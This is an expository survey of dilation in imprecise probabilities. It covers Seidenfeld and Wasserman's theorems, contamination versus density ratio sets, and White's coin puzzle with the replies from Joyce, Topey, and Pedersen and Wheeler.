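# Dilation of imprecise probabilities

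## What dilation is and when it occurs

Dilation is an effect in the theory of imprecise probabilities, where a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, represents a person's beliefs. It occurs when an experiment will make her probability for some claim less precise whatever the result. For example, her probability might be exactly 1/2 before the experiment and range from 0 to 1 after it, and she can know this in advance. Dilation cannot occur if a single probability function represents her beliefs. Her probability for the claim may then rise on one result and fall on another, but it remains a single number, and its value before the experiment is the average of its possible values afterward, weighted by how likely each result is.

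The usual reason for using a set of probabilities is that the evidence does not determine a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn with ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3 given the evidence. On this view, someone who settles on 1/3 for blue is making up information. Many people would also rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability function makes both choices maximise expected winnings.

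Statisticians have a more practical reason for using sets of probabilities. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, and few people trust their prior to be exact, so statisticians run the analysis over a neighbourhood of priors and see how much the conclusion changes. A set can also list the differing opinions of a group.

The set is called a credal set, and the probability functions in it are its members. The lower probability of an event A, written L(A) here, is the smallest value that any member gives to A, and the upper probability U(A) is the largest (strictly, the infimum and the supremum). In the urn, L(blue) = 0 and U(blue) = 2/3. Every member that gives blue the probability b gives yellow 2/3 − b, but the ranges for blue and yellow alone don't show this link.

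Learning works member by member. When the person learns that B is true, she replaces each P(A) with P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B), and the new range runs from L(A | B) to U(A | B), the smallest and largest of the results. Now take a partition, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, each with positive lower probability. The partition dilates A if, for every outcome B on the list,

L(A | B) ≤ L(A) ≤ U(A) ≤ U(A | B),

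and at least one of the outer inequalities is strict. So the old range sits properly inside the new one every time. If both bounds move outwards on every outcome, the dilation is strict. Some authors, among them the philosophers Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, use the plain word for the strict kind only.

### Two fair tosses

The standard example comes from Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. Someone tosses a coin twice. Heads has probability exactly 1/2 on each toss, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way.

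Let x be the probability that both tosses land heads. Two tails then also has probability x, and each mixed result has probability 1/2 − x. The credal set has one member for each x from 0 to 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second becomes x/(1/2) = 2x. If the first lands tails, it becomes (1/2 − x)/(1/2) = 1 − 2x. As x runs from 0 to 1/2, both expressions take every value from 0 to 1. The probability of heads on the second toss therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to the interval [0, 1], whichever way the first lands.

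The extreme members help explain this. At x = 1/2 the second toss always matches the first, and at x = 0 it always lands the opposite way. Before the first toss lands, both members give the second toss an even chance of heads. Afterward, one makes heads certain and the other makes it impossible. Each member's probabilities still average to its original value, as they should. For example, the member with x = 0.4 goes to 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails, which average to 0.5. Only the range across all the members widens whichever way the first toss lands.

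Commenting on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's companion paper, *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), the statistician Constantinos Goutis described the starting value of 1/2 as a precise projection of an imprecise joint distribution. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed that conditioning reveals indeterminacy that was already present in the connection between the events.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that free information is always worth having before a decision. In response, the philosopher Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out dilation to Good, who published a reply, "A little learning can be dangerous", in 1974. The first systematic study was Seidenfeld and Wasserman's *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

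Their paper gives a medical version of the coin example, in which a patient with probability 1/2 of a fatal disease faces a blood test that will widen the range to [0, 1] whatever the result. Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, show that real tests can cause milder dilation. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. If the two add up to 1, sick and healthy people test positive equally often, so the result is uninformative. When studies of a test leave several pairs of values possible, the test dilates a precise starting probability if one of those pairs adds up to 1 and another does not.

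Suppose a patient has a 0.2 probability of disease, and the test is either worthless or 90% accurate for both sick and healthy patients. A positive result gives a range from 0.2 to about 0.69, and a negative result gives one from about 0.03 to 0.2. This is dilation, but not strict dilation, because each result moves only one bound. It is much less alarming than the coin case because the two results still extend the range in opposite directions.

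Such uncertainty about error rates is common, because studies usually score a new test against another test that itself makes mistakes. Obradović and Ziegler re-examined an influential early study of chest CT scans for COVID-19, which had reported a sensitivity of 96.5% against RT-PCR, and found the data consistent with dilation. They did not show that the scans do cause dilation, but even such a high reported sensitivity did not rule it out.

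### What dependence has to do with it

In both examples the trouble lies in how two events hang together. For a given member P, let

d(A, B) = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B).

If d is zero, A and B are stochastically independent under P. Learning B makes A more likely if d is positive and less likely if d is negative. Seidenfeld and Wasserman call the set of all probability functions with d = 0 the surface of independence. Most of their results concern where the credal set lies relative to that surface.

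Theorem 2.1 covers partitions with two outcomes, B and not-B, and credal sets that are closed and convex, meaning that they include their own boundary and every mixture of any two members. If such a partition dilates A, then A and B are independent under at least one member of the set. Suppose there were no such member. Then d would have the same sign throughout the set, because gradually shifting a mixture from a member with positive d to one with negative d would produce a mixture where d is zero, and convexity keeps every such mixture in the set. If d is positive throughout, learning B raises the probability of A under every member, so the lower bound rises, but dilation requires it to fall or stay the same. If d is negative throughout, learning B lowers the upper bound, which dilation also rules out.

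By Theorem 2.2, when dilation is strict, any member that attains L(A | B) has negative dependence between A and B, and any member that attains U(A | B) has positive dependence. If P(A | B) = L(A | B), then strict dilation gives P(A | B) < L(A) ≤ P(A), which means A and B are negatively dependent under P. The proof of the upper case is the same with the inequalities reversed.

Theorem 2.3 gives a sufficient condition on the members that have the extreme probabilities of A before conditioning. Suppose that for every outcome B, A and B are negatively dependent under some member with P(A) = L(A) and positively dependent under some member with P(A) = U(A). Then the partition strictly dilates A, because conditioning on B lowers the first member's probability of A below L(A) and raises the second's above U(A).

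When A starts out with a precise probability, every member of the set assigns it that probability, so the lower and upper bounds are equal. The theorems then reduce to a simple rule that a two-outcome experiment strictly dilates A exactly when A and a given outcome are positively dependent under some members and negatively dependent under others. The two tosses meet this condition because x is above 1/4 for some members and below 1/4 for others.

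When A starts out with a range, there is a gap between what dilation requires and what guarantees it. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed to fill the gap with a condition close to the conclusion of Theorem 2.2, extended to all members near the conditional extremes. It does follow from strict dilation, but it does not guarantee it, as Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed with a small example. Their credal set consists of two probability functions and all mixtures of them:

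| | P(A) | P(A) after E | P(A) after not-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 5/8 | 3/11 | 12/13 |
| Second function | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/18 |

On either outcome, the probability of A rises under one function and falls under the other, and some mixture of the two makes A and E independent. So the proposed condition holds. But the probability of A initially ranges from 0.25 to 0.625, and learning E raises the lower bound to 3/11, or about 0.27, so there is no dilation.

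Dilation fails in the counterexample because the first function's probability for A starts high and does not fall far enough. Wasserman and Seidenfeld gave a condition for two-outcome partitions in 1994 that rules out such cases. It uses the ratio P(A and B)/(P(A)P(B)), which is below 1 under negative dependence. For the member with the lowest conditional value, this ratio must be below L(A)/P(A), not just below 1, so that conditioning brings the probability of A below L(A). In the counterexample the ratio is about 0.44 and would need to be below 0.40. A matching condition applies at the top of the range. Roughly, then, dilation requires the uncertainty about the connection between two events to be large compared with the uncertainty about the event of interest.

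### Independent coins bring dilation with them

Theorem 2.4 largely rules out avoiding dilation by choosing credal sets carefully. Suppose that some event E has a range of probabilities, however narrow, and that the person may add coins to her model that have exactly known biases and are independent of E and of each other under every member of the credal set. Then some event in the enlarged model undergoes strict dilation.

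For example, let E be the claim that a new drug works, with the range [0.3, 0.6], and add the toss of a fair coin that has no bearing on the drug. Let F be the event that either the coin lands heads and the drug works, or it lands tails and the drug does not. A member that gives E probability p gives F probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is, so F starts with a precise probability. If the coin lands heads, F is true exactly when the drug works, and its range becomes [0.3, 0.6]. If it lands tails, F is true exactly when the drug fails, and its range becomes [0.4, 0.7]. Both ranges extend below and above 1/2, so F dilates whichever way the coin lands.

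This construction used the fact that 1/2 lies inside the range for E. If it does not, a second coin can shift the range. For example, if E has the range [0.6, 0.8] and a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.7, then "the drug works and the biased coin lands heads" has the range [0.42, 0.56]. This range contains 1/2, so the construction works as before with the new event in place of E. If the range for E lies wholly below 1/2, the same method works with the claim that the drug does not work. A suitable bias exists for any range that has some width.

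The assumptions are weak, since almost anyone who uses probabilities will grant that there could be a coin with a known bias that has nothing to do with the drug. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that anyone who admits fair coins and wants to rule out dilation must give up non-trivial ranges and use precise probabilities everywhere. The remaining ways to avoid dilation are to weaken the sense in which the coin is independent of E, or to give up updating member by member.

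How serious the choice is depends on what the set represents. Levi distinguished a person who has a precise probability that nobody has fully worked out from a person whose beliefs are indeterminate even after complete reflection. For a statistician who uses a set because a precise prior is hard to work out, dilation is a temporary problem that more work on the prior will reduce. A person with indeterminate beliefs has no more precise probability to find. She may accept a bet on A at the price L(A), since no member of the set gives it a negative expected value, while knowing that some member will give it one after any result. Wasserman has said publicly that he finds this unacceptable, but Seidenfeld has not.

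### Contamination and density ratio sets

Theorem 2.4 guarantees that some event is dilated, but that event may be artificial. Whether dilation occurs for the events in an ordinary statistical model depends on what kind of set of probabilities is used.

A popular choice is the contamination model. One takes a reference distribution, gives it weight 1 − ε, and lets the remaining ε be any distribution whatever. Say ε is 10%, and A and B are independent with probability 1/2 each under the reference distribution. Then A has lower probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and upper probability 0.55. After learning B, the lowest value comes from the member whose whole 10% falls on cases where B is true and A false:

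L(A | B) = 0.225/(0.225 + 0.225 + 0.1) ≈ 0.41.

The upper value is about 0.59 by the same reasoning, and learning not-B gives the same range. So the interval widens from [0.45, 0.55] to roughly [0.41, 0.59] either way. This happens because B has a probability of only about one half, while the contamination can lie entirely inside B. Learning B can therefore raise the contamination's share of the probability from 10% to about 18%.

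Dilation does not require exact independence. With these numbers, the model dilates A as long as the reference probability of A given B is strictly between 0.45 and 0.55. If the reference distribution is continuous on the real line, independent events always exist, so every contamination model around it dilates some event, however small ε is.

A density ratio set limits relative odds instead. A distribution belongs to the set only if the ratio of its density to the reference distribution's density is at most k times as large at any point as at any other. In the same example, setting k = 11/9 again gives A the range [0.45, 0.55], but this range stays the same after learning either B or not-B.

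No such set ever dilates. Before conditioning, the lower and upper odds on A are the reference odds divided by k and multiplied by k. After learning B, they are the new reference odds divided and multiplied by the same k. Dilation would require the lower odds to fall and the upper odds to rise, which is impossible because both move in the same direction as the reference odds.

Theorem 4.1 concerns neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. These are closed, convex sets of bounded densities that treat all parts of the interval alike, so that a set containing one density also contains every rearrangement of it. Apart from the set containing only the uniform distribution, such a neighbourhood is immune to dilation if and only if it is a density ratio set for some k. Immunity does not depend on size, so even a tiny contamination set dilates, while a huge density ratio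 set does not. The theorem does not cover sets that lack this symmetry or that surround some other distribution.

This does not contradict Theorem 2.4. A density ratio set has non-trivial ranges and never dilates, but adding an independent coin changes the set. Suppose again that k = 11/9 and E has the range [0.45, 0.55]. In a density ratio set that covers both E and a coin, the coin has the same range, and some members make it depend on E. The matching event F then has the range [0.45, 0.55] both before and after the toss. Requiring the coin to be exactly fair and independent of E under every member discards most of the set, and what remains is no longer a density ratio set. F now has probability exactly 1/2 before the toss and the range [0.45, 0.55] after it. Both models give F the same range after the toss, but F dilates only in the second because its probability was precise beforehand.

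Real data usually cause less dilation than the coin constructions. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider a coin of unknown bias. A person divides the possible biases into equal intervals and assigns a probability to each, but doesn't specify how that probability is distributed within the interval. With ten intervals at 0.1 each, a single toss dilates the probabilities of only the middle two. The probability that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.5 goes from exactly 0.1 to about [0.07, 0.11] after heads and [0.09, 0.13] after tails. With a hundred intervals, a toss still dilates only the middle two. They conceded, however, that nobody had a measure of how often dilation affects the events that people care about.

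More data does not always remove dilation. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied the extent of dilation in follow-up work that led to their 1997 paper *Divisive Conditioning*. Consider the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of a normal distribution, whose length is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Before the data arrive, the probability that the interval will contain the mean is 0.95 under every prior. With a set of contaminated priors, the range of posterior probabilities that it contains the mean spreads towards [0, 1] as n increases. This is because some priors in the set concentrate their contamination just outside the interval, where the data fit almost as well as they do inside, while the smooth part of the prior is spread over values that the data have ruled out. A slightly longer interval, with length proportional to √(log n / n) and a large enough constant,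 avoids this because the data then count heavily enough against every value outside it.

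## White's coin puzzle and Joyce's reply

Philosophers took a wide interest in dilation only after Roger White used it to argue that imprecise credences are irrational, in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). White's argument centres on a coin puzzle. In Topey's version, from *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), Mark has no idea whether some claim p is true, but knows that Jack knows. Jack takes a coin that Mark knows to be fair and paints over it, so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. Jack then writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p" facing up.

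Five claims about Mark all look reasonable:

- Before the toss his credence in p is imprecise, say [0, 1], because he has no evidence either way.
- Before the toss his credence in heads is 1/2, because the coin is fair.
- After he sees the label, his credence in p equals his credence in heads, because "p" is on the heads side exactly if p is true.
- Seeing the label does not change his credence in p.
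- Seeing the label does not change his credence in heads.

These claims cannot all be true. If neither credence changes and the two end up equal, they were equal to begin with, so Mark's credence in p was 1/2 all along, not a range.

If seeing the label "p" sharpened Mark's credence in p to 1/2, seeing "not p" would have done the same, so he would know before the toss that his credence would end up at 1/2. According to the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, your present credence should match the credence you know you will rationally have after learning more. Mark should then have started at 1/2. The dispute is over his credence in p before the toss and his credence in heads after it. White denies that Mark's credence in p should be imprecise. The usual theory of imprecise credences, on which Mark updates every member of his credal set, implies that his credence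 in heads should change.

### How the label dilates heads

Take a member of Mark's credal set that gives p the probability x. Like every other member, it gives heads 1/2. Assume also that p and heads are independent under it. White's proof needs this assumption but does not state it, as Topey points out. It is hard to fault, since the truth of p affects only where Jack writes the labels, and the labels have no influence on how a fair coin falls. There are four cases:

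| Case | Label facing up | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| p true, heads | "p" | x/2 |
| p true, tails | "not p" | x/2 |
| p false, heads | "not p" | (1 − x)/2 |
| p false, tails | "p" | (1 − x)/2 |

The label "p" faces up exactly when the coin lands heads if and only if p is true. Its probability is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, whatever x is. So

P(heads | heads if and only if p) = (x/2)/(1/2) = x = P(p).

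If "not p" faces up instead, the probability of heads becomes 1 − x. Across the members, x takes every value from 0 to 1, so Mark's credence in heads goes from exactly 1/2 to [0, 1] whichever label faces up. His range for p stays at [0, 1], because neither label changes the probability that any member gives p.

This is the construction behind Seidenfeld and Wasserman's Theorem 2.4 with the roles exchanged. In the drug example, learning how the coin landed dilated the probability that the coin matched the drug, whereas here Mark learns that the coin matches p, and the probability of heads dilates.

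### White's case against dilation

Mark still knows that the coin is fair. David Lewis's Principal Principle tells him to set his credence in an outcome equal to its known chance, unless he has evidence that bears on the outcome more directly. Seeing the letter p on the painted coin hardly seems like such evidence when Mark knows nothing about p. It seems absurd that seeing it should leave him with no opinion about the outcome of a fair toss.

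In a more everyday example from White, four out of five chocolates in a box have cherry fillings and the rest have caramel, and you pick one at random. It is round with a swirl on top, and you have no idea how many of the round ones with swirls are cherry. Most people would keep their credence in cherry at 4/5. But suppose the box holds ten shapes in equal numbers. Any one shape could be all cherry or all caramel, so a credal set that allows every possible arrangement dilates from 4/5 to [0, 1] whichever shape you see. Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White’s Coin Puzzle*, compares this to the case of a cancer patient whose diagnosis has a five-year survival rate of 73%, but who has also worked with a suspect chemical. If there are records of only three other such patients, it seems sensible to go back to the 73%. Lingamneni thinks a person can do this without accepting a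 general rule against imprecision.

Reflection also seems to count against dilation. Mark knows before the toss that his credence in heads will be [0, 1] whichever label he sees, and that he will reach it by responding rationally to more evidence. So, by Reflection, his credence should already be [0, 1]. But then he would be ignoring the fairness of the coin even before the toss. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern describe the problem as a clash between deferring to known chances and deferring to your own better-informed future self.

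The same problem arises when another person defers to Mark. Suppose an onlooker hears only that Mark, who is rational, has seen the label. The onlooker knows that Mark has more evidence and that his credence in heads is now [0, 1]. If people should defer to those who are rational and know more, the onlooker's credence should dilate too. Yet the onlooker hasn't learned which label came up, and knew all along that one of them would.

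Giving up numerical ranges does not solve the problem. Before the toss, Mark is equally confident of heads and tails, but he has no view on how likely p is compared with not-p. Once he sees "p", he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. If he still can't compare p with not-p, he can no longer compare heads with tails. Eva and Stern prove that losses of opinion like this follow from weak rules for judgements of the form "I am at least as confident in this as in that", without any credences. The puzzle is therefore a problem for suspending judgement in general.

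White instead returns, with reservations, to the principle of indifference, which says that if your evidence gives you no more reason to believe one claim than another, you should have the same credence in both. Mark's credence in p is then 1/2, seeing the label gives him no evidence about heads, and the puzzle does not arise.

The best-known objection to the principle is that its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that a square is at most two feet wide. Dividing the widths into two equal bands gives probability 1/2 that it is under one foot wide. Dividing the areas into four equal bands gives probability 1/4 that it is under one square foot, which is the same claim. White replies that the judgements of symmetry already conflict before anyone assigns a number. If your evidence supports the two width bands equally and the four area bands equally,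 it must also support the second area band as much as the top three together, which is plainly false. So at least one of the judgements is wrong, whether or not the principle is right. But we still don't know which one, and the principle is useful only where the symmetry is clear.

### A million coins

White also considers repeating the puzzle with many coins. Suppose there are a million, each labelled with its own claim and that claim's negation. The claims are unrelated, and Mark's credence in each is [0.4, 0.6]. Before the tosses, he is practically certain that about half will land heads, say between 490,000 and 510,000. After he sees the labels, his credence that any given coin landed heads is [0.4, 0.6]. Yet surely he should still be practically certain that about half landed heads.

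Whether he can be depends on which members are in his credal set. A member that gives 0.6 to every claim causes no trouble. About half the labels will show a claim and half a negation, so its expected number of heads is about

500,000 × 0.6 + 500,000 × 0.4 = 500,000.

Lingamneni discusses an even more extreme case, in which all the claims are true. Then every coin showing a claim landed heads and every coin showing a negation landed tails, but half of all the coins still landed heads.

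The trouble comes from members whose values happen to line up with the labels. One such member gives 0.6 to each claim whose coin shows the claim, and 0.4 to each claim whose coin shows the negation. It now gives every coin a 0.6 probability of heads, so its expected number of heads is 600,000. The standard deviation is only about 490, so "about half" is practically impossible on this member. Another member has the opposite values and an expected number of 400,000.

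No one could pick out these members in advance. Each member assigns a probability of nearly 1 beforehand to its own values not lining up closely with the labels. But if the set contains every combination of values, some member lines up with whatever labels appear. The labels are no evidence against that member, because every member gives each label a probability of 1/2. So Mark's credence that about half the coins landed heads goes from nearly 1 to a range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, whatever labels he sees. Similarly, the confidence intervals in the last section are reliable under every prior before the data arrive but not afterward.

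White's objection fails with a smaller credal set. If every member gives the same value to all million claims, the expected number of heads stays close to half, typically within a hundred or so. Such a set might suit a case where all the claims come from one source of unknown reliability, but it doesn't suit a million unrelated claims, because Mark has no evidence that they are equally likely. Anyone who thinks the credal set should contain everything the evidence allows will have trouble excluding the members White's objection relies on, and I think this makes the million coins a harder case for that view than the single coin.

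### Joyce's reply

The philosopher James Joyce answered White in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). Joyce accepts the dilation and calls it "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities" (quoted in Topey). He argues that the label is evidence about heads, and that the two labels would leave Mark in different states of belief.

If Mark were certain of p, seeing "p" would tell him that the coin had landed heads. If his credence in p were 0.9, seeing "p" would raise his credence in heads to 0.9. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the label is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in p is exactly 1/2. So the claim that the label leaves his credence in heads at 1/2, together with the other claims about the coin, rules out a precise credence of 0.9 in p just as it rules out a range. Dylan Dodd's 2013 reply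 to White makes a similar point, treating the puzzle more as an argument for the principle of indifference than as one against imprecision.

This also weakens the appeal to known chance. The Principal Principle makes an exception for evidence that bears on the outcome, and the label is such evidence for anyone who leans towards p or not-p. Mark has no settled view on whether the label counts for or against heads, or how strongly, which is different from being sure that it is irrelevant. White can still insist that a person who knows nothing about p should ignore the label, but that intuition may not be reliable. Hart and Titelbaum argue that updating on an "if and only if" claim is unintuitive even with precise credences.

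The reply to the Reflection argument depends on following individual members through the toss:

| Probability of p | Heads before | Heads after "p" | Heads after "not p" | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

As with the two tosses in the last section, each member's possible later values average to its starting value, so every member obeys Reflection. Only the range across members violates it, because that range is [0, 1] whichever label comes up, even though almost every member has a different value for each label. Joyce calls the two later states complementary. The members that make heads likely after "p" make it unlikely after "not p".

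The same reasoning applies to the onlooker, who hears that Mark has seen a label but not which one. Every member of the onlooker's credal set stays at 1/2. To dilate, the onlooker would have to defer to Mark's range while ignoring that it could represent either of two states.

White's version of the Reflection argument also needs a range symmetric around 1/2. If Mark's credence in p were [0.3, 0.6], his credence in heads would become [0.3, 0.6] if he saw one label and [0.4, 0.7] if he saw the other. That credence would still dilate, but he would not know in advance which range he would end up with. Topey mentions Scott Sturgeon's suggestion that indifference might sharpen credences only where the evidence is symmetric around one value. This would remove the cases where White's Reflection argument applies directly, but dilation would remain in the others.

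### Topey's rejoinder

Topey accepts Joyce's mathematics but doubts that it is enough to block Reflection. After seeing one label, Mark is certain that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, and after seeing the other, he is certain that it landed heads if and only if p is false. But people with precise credences also end up in different states of mind, and Reflection still applies to them.

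Topey's example is the Birthday Predicament. Mark drank too much at his party and can't remember who came. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda was there, 0.7 that Becky was and 0.7 that Carl was. Jill says that tomorrow she will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Whichever he hears, his credence that Amanda came will be 0.5. In one case he will link Amanda's presence to Becky's and in the other to Carl's, but the difference seems irrelevant, so he should move to 0.5 now.

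He should, but Jill's promise is itself evidence, because it rules out both Amanda coming without the other two and the other two coming without her. A precise credence cannot rise on every possible message unless something has already changed it, so the promise must be what moves Mark from 0.3 to 0.5. Once he has taken it into account, his credence equals the average of its possible later values. In the coin puzzle every member is already at that average before the toss, so by the same reasoning Mark should stay at 1/2.

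Topey overlooks another difference between the two cases. If a precise credence will be 0.5 on either message, its average must be 0.5, whatever else differs between the two states. If a range will be the same on either message, the averages of its members may still span a different range, because a member can be high in the range on one message and low on the other. This gives Joyce a reason to apply Reflection to members and not to ranges, without treating every psychological difference as important.

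In a second argument, Topey tries to show that Joyce must treat Mark's credences in p and in not-p as different. Joyce holds that Mark's credence in heads after seeing "p" differs from his credence in heads after seeing "not p". After Mark sees "p", his credence in heads is the same as his credence in p, and after he sees "not p", it is the same as his credence in not-p. Seeing either label doesn't change his credence in p or in not-p. So these two credences must have differed before the toss, even though Mark had the same evidence for both, namely none.

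Joyce can accept this conclusion if a credence is more than a range. Both p and not-p have the range [0, 1], but almost every member of Mark's credal set gives them different probabilities. For example, a member that gives p 0.9 gives not-p 0.1. Mark has no settled view about which claim is likelier, so he is not equally confident in them. Imprecise credences are supposed to capture this difference between suspended judgement and equal confidence.

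Topey anticipates this answer and objects that it would make identical imprecise credences nearly impossible, because two claims could share one only if Mark were certain that both were true or both false. That doesn't follow. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed twice and, under every member, the tosses are independent given the bias. Each member then assigns heads the same probability on both tosses, so Mark's credences in the two are fully identical, yet he is far from certain that the tosses will match. The condition that Topey finds hard to identify is that every member assigns the two claims equal probability. This holds for heads and tails on a fair coin but not for p and not-p.

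The answer also does not favour p over not-p. For every member of Mark's credal set that gives p the probability x, another gives it 1 − x, so swapping p and not-p leaves the set as a whole unchanged. This symmetry reflects his equal lack of evidence for both claims.

Topey also asks whether such facts about the set correspond to anything in Mark's mind, or are only products of the mathematics. On Joyce's account, a person makes comparative judgements, such as that one claim is more likely than another or that two claims are independent, and the set represents those judgements. Joyce does not claim that anyone keeps track of infinitely many probability functions. One of Mark's judgements links heads to p, and he would notice if the link were reversed. If he later learned that p was true, he would become certain of heads if the coin had shown one label, and of tails if it had shown the other.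 The range [0, 1] leaves out this link, so it cannot fully describe what he believes about the coin.

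## Whether a better model or updating rule avoids dilation

White and Joyce agree that someone with an imprecise credence in p must dilate on heads, but disagree about whether that is acceptable. Pedersen and Wheeler deny that she must dilate, and they call the controversy "a run-of-the-mill model selection problem". On their view, the theory of imprecise probabilities leaves open which credal set fits the coin puzzle, and White and Joyce each picked a set without noticing that they were making a choice.

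### Three kinds of independence

Their argument depends on three relations between events:

- B is epistemically irrelevant to A if the lower and upper probabilities of A stay the same whether the person learns B or not-B.
- A and B are epistemically independent if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other.
- A and B are completely stochastically independent if P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) for every member of the credal set.

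For a single probability function, these three relations coincide, because P(A | B) = P(A) is equivalent to P(A and B) = P(A)P(B), which is symmetric in A and B. For a set, complete stochastic independence still guarantees the other two relations, because conditioning doesn't change any member's probability. The other two don't guarantee complete stochastic independence, because irrelevance concerns only the ends of the range, which can stay the same while individual members' probabilities change.

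Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate this with a coin so thick that it can land on its edge. It lands black side up with probability 0.3, white side up with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. Someone tosses it twice and announces a colour each time. When it lands on its edge, he picks the colour for reasons of his own, and his choice on the second toss may depend on his first announcement. The probability of "black" on the second toss is between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever he said first, so the first announcement is irrelevant to the second.

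This story does not make the second announcement irrelevant to the first. In one member of the set, he calls every first edge black and every second edge whatever colour he announced first. The probability of "black" on the first toss is then 0.7. If he says "black" on the second, the probability that he also said it on the first rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Another member gives about 0.16, and the two extremes are the same if he says "white" on the second. So the second announcement dilates the first from [0.3, 0.7] to about [0.16, 0.84], even though the first is irrelevant to the second.

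Pedersen and Wheeler want the announcements to be epistemically independent, so they impose the limits of 0.3 and 0.7 in both directions. That removes the member just described, but not all dependence. Suppose he calls half of the first edges black and still repeats himself on second edges. The probability of a first "black" is then 0.5, and it becomes 0.7 after a second "black" and 0.3 after a second "white". This member stays within the limits, so the announcements can be epistemically independent without being completely stochastically independent.

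### The fair coin and the mystery coin

Their version of White's puzzle has a fair coin and a mystery coin, whose probability of heads, b, could be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Someone tosses both independently and truthfully announces whether they match. The mystery coin takes the place of p in White's puzzle, so by the same calculation the fair coin's probability of heads becomes b after "match" and 1 − b after "no match". Either announcement therefore dilates the fair coin's probability from 1/2 to the full range between 0 and 1, and leaves the mystery coin's range unchanged.

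Pedersen and Wheeler agree with Joyce that the fair coin and the announcement are dependent, since they are stochastically independent only if b = 1/2. But they also agree with White that the announcement is irrelevant to the agent's credence in the fair coin. In their view, White was wrong to think that irrelevance requires complete stochastic independence, which would force b to be 1/2, and Joyce was wrong to think that the theory compels anyone who accepts the dependence to dilate.

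They call dilation proper if the credal set correctly represents what the person knows about how the events are connected, and improper if the set leaves out something she knows. Two tosses with an unknown connection give proper dilation. The dilation of the fair coin is improper, they say, because she knows that the announcement is irrelevant to the coin and her set leaves this out. To include it, they build another joint set, in which "match" has probability 1/2 and the fair coin has probability 1/2 of heads given either announcement. They offer this set mainly to show that such a model is possible, and less to argue that everyone should adopt it.

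Pedersen and Wheeler also say that learning that the fair coin landed heads should dilate "match", because the bias of the mystery coin is unknown. The model cannot produce this result while keeping the probability of heads given "match" at 1/2. "Heads" and "match" each have probability exactly 1/2 under every member of the set, so P(heads | match) and P(match | heads) both equal 2P(heads and match). One event can be irrelevant to another without the reverse being true, as the thick coin shows, but not when both events start at exactly 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler acknowledge that they need a different method of constructing the joint set for the second question, which amounts to using two models of one situation.

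The new set also gives the mystery coin a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads. It lands heads if the fair coin lands heads and the two match, or if the fair coin lands tails and they don't match, and each of these cases has probability 1/4 in the new set. Letting the tosses depend on each other would not change this, because the calculation does not assume independence.

So anyone who wants to keep the fair coin's probability at 1/2 has to give up the range of probabilities for the mystery coin, the truthfulness of the announcement, or the rule that she conditions her original set on what she hears. Pedersen and Wheeler consider a variant in which the announcement is independent of each toss, and they grant that the announcement is then no longer a reliable report. In the original example, they keep the range and the truthful announcement, so they give up conditioning.

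Even that is not enough, because once she hears "match", she knows that the two coins landed the same way up and should have the same credence in heads for both. If her credence for the fair coin stays at 1/2, her credence for the mystery coin has to move to 1/2 as well. The same happens after "no match", so her credence for the mystery coin would become precise whatever she heard. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies this reverse of dilation, which conditioning each member of the set separately cannot produce. If a member gives the mystery coin a 0.9 probability of heads, its probabilities after the two announcements must average 0.9, so they can't both be 1/2.

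Using the label "improper" therefore assumes the point in dispute. She knows that one coin is fair, that the tosses don't affect each other and that the announcement is true, and the original set represents all of this. The claim that the announcement is irrelevant to the fair coin goes beyond this, and Joyce rejects it.

### Guessing by a coin

Pedersen and Wheeler support the credence of 1/2 with a betting argument they credit to Clark Glymour. An opponent picks b and keeps it fixed for an unlimited series of rounds. Whenever the coins match, the bettor guesses how they landed, winning a euro if right and losing one if wrong. If she guesses by tossing another fair coin, she is right half the time whatever b is, so her expected loss is zero. If she used some other policy and the opponent knew it, he could choose b to exploit her. For example, if she always guessed heads, setting b = 0.2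 would cost her an average of 60 cents per matched round. They conclude that the announcement is irrelevant to both her beliefs and choices.

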